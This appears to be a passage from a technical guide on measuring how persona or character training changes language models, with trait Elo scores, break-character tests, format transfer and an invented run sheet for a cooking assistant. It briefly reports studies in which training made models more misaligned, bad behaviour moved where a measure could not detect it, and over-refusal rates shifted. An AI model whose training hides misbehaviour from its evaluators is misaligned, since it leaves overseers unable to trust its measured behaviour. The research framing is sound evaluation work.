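- Traits that the developer never meant to change haven't moved.

A questionnaire is a poor way to run these checks, and it is better to test what a model does. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on people's essays. The models then answered a personality questionnaire more consistently, but the essays lacked the cues needed to reproduce the writers' personalities.

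### Choices between 150 traits

The paired choices that Maiya and colleagues used to compare models' styles can also show whether training has changed a character. After 25,000 choices between traits such as "pedantic" and "supportive", each of the 150 or so traits gets an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. If one trait scores d points more than another, the model should choose it in

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

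of their meetings, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 76% for a lead of 200.

Comparing the scores before and after training shows how the whole character changed. The loving persona and the flourishing persona (which puts humanity's good first) both made Llama less arrogant. But the loving model became gentler and more contemplative, while the flourishing model gave more weight to ethics and became less sycophantic. Training also weakened opposing traits, even though the constitutions described only the desired ones.

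The correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 when the models became loving, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer could use the same statistic to follow one model over time. If the ranking after a round still correlates closely with the seed model's, the character is probably intact. If it has moved back towards the original model's ranking, the control has diluted the character.

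Small changes in a trait's score are weak evidence that the trait has changed, because each trait appears in only about 330 of the 25,000 choices and its score has a random error of roughly 20 points. With 150 traits, seven or eight would seem to have changed by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Running the test twice on the unchanged seed model shows how large these chance changes are. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of misalignment rather than personas. Kaplan found that two samples from an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

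The judge is a weakness too, because Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air, the same model that had written the teacher's answers. Its judgments may therefore reflect its own version of each trait. The researchers acknowledge this risk of circularity and suggest adding human raters and a second judge.

### Instructions to break character

To test whether each character was more than role-play, Maiya and colleagues had each model answer 500 new prompts, first as written and then with each of eight instructions added, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A small classifier trained to recognise the 11 personas then predicted which one each answer showed.

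Personas set by a system prompt often reverted to generic helpfulness. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity towards a trait, preserved personas much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Character training did best on average, and distillation followed by the introspective stage worked better than distillation alone.

Another test applied milder pressure. The original model wrote the first answer, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model had to continue from that out-of-character text. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly.

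| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The introspective stage, a single pass of self-training, therefore made these characters more consistent. Qwen's lower scores fit a remark in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, that Qwen's default personality is more rigid and harder to remove.

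The classifier's main weakness for judging a control is that it identifies a persona without measuring its strength. It might still correctly identify a humorous assistant that had lost half its humour. It also has to pick one of the 11 personas, even when an answer sounds like an ordinary assistant. A developer should add the original model's answers as a twelfth class and score the trait's strength separately.

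A trait can keep its direction but become much weaker. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train small models to favour either logic or feelings, then prompted them to do the opposite. In one task, a model chose between machines with uncertain payouts. Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with the shorter record 74% of the time before training and 31% after training towards feelings. When prompted to use logic, the original model picked it 79% of the time and the trained model 66%. The trained preference remained, but the gap between the two models shrank by more than two-thirds.

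The assistant should follow some instructions to drop a style. One of the eight that Maiya and colleagues used was "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", and a user who types that should get a neutral answer. But the assistant should keep its character when a request denies that the character is real, so the developer should test the two kinds of request separately.

### New topics and new formats

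A good test prompt lets the model show the trait without asking for it. For example, one of the 12 prompts that Roe and colleagues used to test for bliss was "I am so sleepy."

Traits seem to carry over to new topics fairly well. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on one subject and then questioned on others, such as health, careers and car maintenance. Sycophancy and confident fabrication appeared strongly on the new subjects, and malice appeared more weakly.

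A persona is harder to preserve in new formats. In an informal experiment posted online in 2026, models with ten of the Open Character Training personas worked as agents, using tools over several steps and then sending an email. The persona classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the models' chat answers but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09. The models lost less of their character when they just drafted an email without tools, so the agent setting probably caused most of the drop.

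However, the classifier had learned from chat answers, so it may have missed signs of character that look different in an email. Some of the loss may be welcome, since someone who asks for an email to their landlord probably wants it in their own voice. The developer has to decide which kinds of writing should show the character before treating its absence as a failure.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found better transfer for a different kind of trait. They trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to be cautious with money and other resources. The training situations were open-ended, while the tests included fixed menus of gambles, decisions inside longer documents and choices made through tool calls. In the altered formats, the two Qwen models trained with the best-performing constitution chose correctly 90% and 95% of the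 time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. Caution is a preference about outcomes, so it may survive a change of format more easily than a sense of humour.

Models keep some of their style when they work as agents. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models have distinct habits that persist across many tasks and the software that runs them, though it studied models' existing traits rather than added personas.

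If the assistant can reason before answering, the developer should test it with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the two differed by about 1 point on questions about self-interest, but with reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice was 30 points less aligned. An assistant's persona might also change depending on whether reasoning is on.

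### Traits that nobody meant to change

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) is the most direct study of unintended changes. The researchers trained one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, towards 11 different characters and scored each result against all 11 constitutions. The models answered moral dilemmas and judged one another's answers without being told which model had written them. The Elo scores from these judgements are on a different scale from those of Maiya and colleagues, so the two sets aren't comparable.

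Training raised the intended trait by 156 points on average, and humour by 226. But sarcasm training also raised the misalignment score by 140 points, more than the 115 points from training a model to be misaligned. Training for any character other than goodness, even the loving one, lowered the goodness score. The original model had already been trained to be helpful and harmless, which may have left its goodness score more room to fall than to rise.

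The dilemmas were about AI risk, so a sarcastic answer could easily sound malicious, and the misaligned models were among the judges. The main results come from models that had finished only the DPO stage, so they don't show what training on self-written text adds. When a system prompt, rather than training, made the model sarcastic, sarcasm was no longer linked with misalignment.

The link may also depend on the model. *Context Awareness*, an informal post, trained models with the same personas on harmful data. Every persona reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers on Qwen. Most did on Llama too, but sarcasm raised the rate dramatically.

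Some change in related traits seems normal. Dhoot and colleagues found that making a model risk-averse also strengthened its preference for immediate rewards, in all four models they tested. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports that steering one personality trait moved others even after the researchers had removed the overlap between the traits' directions inside the model. A developer therefore needs to limit how far each important trait may move, because a rule against any movement would reject every model.

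A model's ability can change too. In Maiya and colleagues' results, Qwen's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one. Each drop is about four times the random error in the difference. Qwen's score on a reasoning test rose by more than 10 points. Maiya and colleagues still conclude that only their malicious persona notably reduced general ability.

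### One round from start to finish

The following run sheet is invented. The cooking assistant should now be warm and lightly humorous. The round uses 12,000 transcripts, and a fifth of them are technical, such as explanations of why a sauce splits.

1. Set the limits before generating anything. The seed model answers 1,000 test requests: 600 everyday ones, 200 technical ones and 200 from people who are upset. Its average warmth is 60, and after reading answers at several scores, the developer accepts anything from 57 to 63. It jokes in 31% of everyday and technical answers. Chance could move that figure by nearly 5 points, so the range is 27% to 36%. "Kitchen magic" is in 5% of answers and gets a ceiling of 2%.
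2. Choose the anchor share. In a trial batch, the judge's selection raises "kitchen magic" from 5% to 7.3%, a selection factor of 1.5. The threshold is one third, so the developer commissions 4,800 transcripts written in character, or 40%.
3. Generate two answers to each of 7,200 other requests and let the judge keep the better one.
4. Cap the phrases. "Kitchen magic" appears in 527 of the selected answers and 48 of the human-written ones. The cap is 1% of the dataset, or 120, so editors remove the phrase from 455 transcripts. Signature phrases have caps of their own.
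5. Filter the extremes. About 150 generated answers exceed the warmth ceiling for their kind of request. The developer replaces them with the answers that the judge rejected, if those are suitable, and then recounts the phrases in case the replacements have brought any back.
6. Train a fresh copy of the original model on the 12,000 transcripts.
7. Test the new model on the same 1,000 requests, which appear nowhere in the training data.

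| Test | Seed model | Limit | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warmth, 0–100 | 60 | 57–63 | 61 |
| Jokes in everyday and technical answers together | 31% | 27–36% | 29% |
| Jokes in everyday answers | 35% | 30–40% | 36% |
| Jokes in technical answers | 20% | 12–28% | **6%** |
| Jokes in answers to people who are upset | 1% | At most 3% | 1% |
| Jokes in everyday answers after "do not role-play" | 30% | 25–35% | 31% |
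| Flattery, 0–100 | 20 | At most 23 | 21 |
| "Kitchen magic" in all answers | 5% | At most 2% | 1% |

The assistant has nearly stopped joking in its technical answers, where humour fell by 14 points, well beyond the 8 that chance might explain. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss this and accept the model, because the tic has fallen below its ceiling and the assistant jokes about as often as before overall.

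To find the cause, the developer counts jokes in the 2,400 technical transcripts after each step. The count fell from 480 after the judge's selection to 135 after the cap. The seed model had built most of its technical jokes around "kitchen magic", and the editors deleted the joke along with the phrase. The anchor text couldn't make up for the loss because its writers, all home cooks, had covered only everyday requests and requests from upset people.

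The last step is to accept, adjust or roll back, by rules that the developer wrote down before seeing the results:

- Accept the model if every score is within its limit, and a second training run with another random seed agrees.
- Adjust if the failure is one of style and the developer can trace it to a particular step. Repair the data, train again and repeat all the tests.
- Roll back if the assistant jokes with people who are upset, if an unintended trait passes its limit, if general ability falls, or if two adjustments haven't worked. Return to the last accepted model and take the round's transcripts out of the pool, or accumulation will carry the fault into later rounds.

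This model needs adjusting, so the editors go back to the 345 technical answers that lost a joke and write a different joke for each.

*C-Instrument* (2026), a paper on when a model should refuse a request, describes a stricter rule of this kind for new training data. In one case, the model learned the intended topic from the data, but its overall accuracy fell from 0.944 to 0.916 and it did worse on privacy and discrimination, so the data was rejected under the rule.

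### Working out which control caused a change

Even if the repaired model passes, the developer doesn't know how much the anchor text and the cap each contributed. As with a filter and a corrected reward, that takes four runs: an untreated one, one with each control alone and one with both, all with the same requests and number of transcripts. In the invented example, before the repair, the results might be:

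| Run | "Kitchen magic" | Jokes in technical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 7.3% | 20% |
| Anchor text only | 4.8% | 20% |
| Cap only | 1% | 6% |
| Both | 1% | 6% |

The cap accounts for nearly all of the fall in the tic and all of the lost humour. This isn't a reason to drop the anchor text, which is mainly meant to slow growth over later rounds, an effect that one round can't test. Each row should be an average over at least three random seeds, which takes at least 12 training runs. If that is too expensive, the developer can do the comparison on a smaller model and repeat only the most important runs at full size.

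Showing which changes come from training itself requires a neutral run, because an untreated run still trains the model on a character. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models to speak as people with various beliefs, and trained one set to speak as a person with none of those beliefs in particular. With users in distress, the neutral version of Llama 3.1 8B suggested seeking help 33 percentage points less often than the untrained model, and the neutral version of Qwen3 8B did so 23 points less often. Without the neutral versions, the researchers might have attributed these drops to the beliefs. Dhoot and colleagues similarly used control constitutions and found that the Qwen models' preferences became less decisive because of the training method, not risk aversion.

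The final test also needs requests that no one used to tune a filter, cap or judge. Otherwise the developer may keep changing the filter until it suits those requests. *C-Instrument* reports a problem that a familiar test can miss. Training cut needless refusals from 22.4% to 12.8%, but it also made the model more willing to answer requests it should refuse. This increase appeared on every independent test set but was barely visible on the main test. Resolution, a research organisation, similarly says in a 2026 post on personas that training directly against a measure can push bad behaviour to where the measure no longer detects it.

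The developer can keep one set of requests for everyday tuning and another for deciding whether to accept the model, preferably with a different judge. Once a result from the second set has guided a repair, as the technical requests did here, those requests belong in the first set, and the developer needs new ones to test the repaired model.

When a test finds no change, the developer should work out how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. For jokes in 200 technical answers, that is about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a fall from 20% to 14%. Halving that figure takes four times as many distinct requests, because six rewordings of one question add little information beyond the original.
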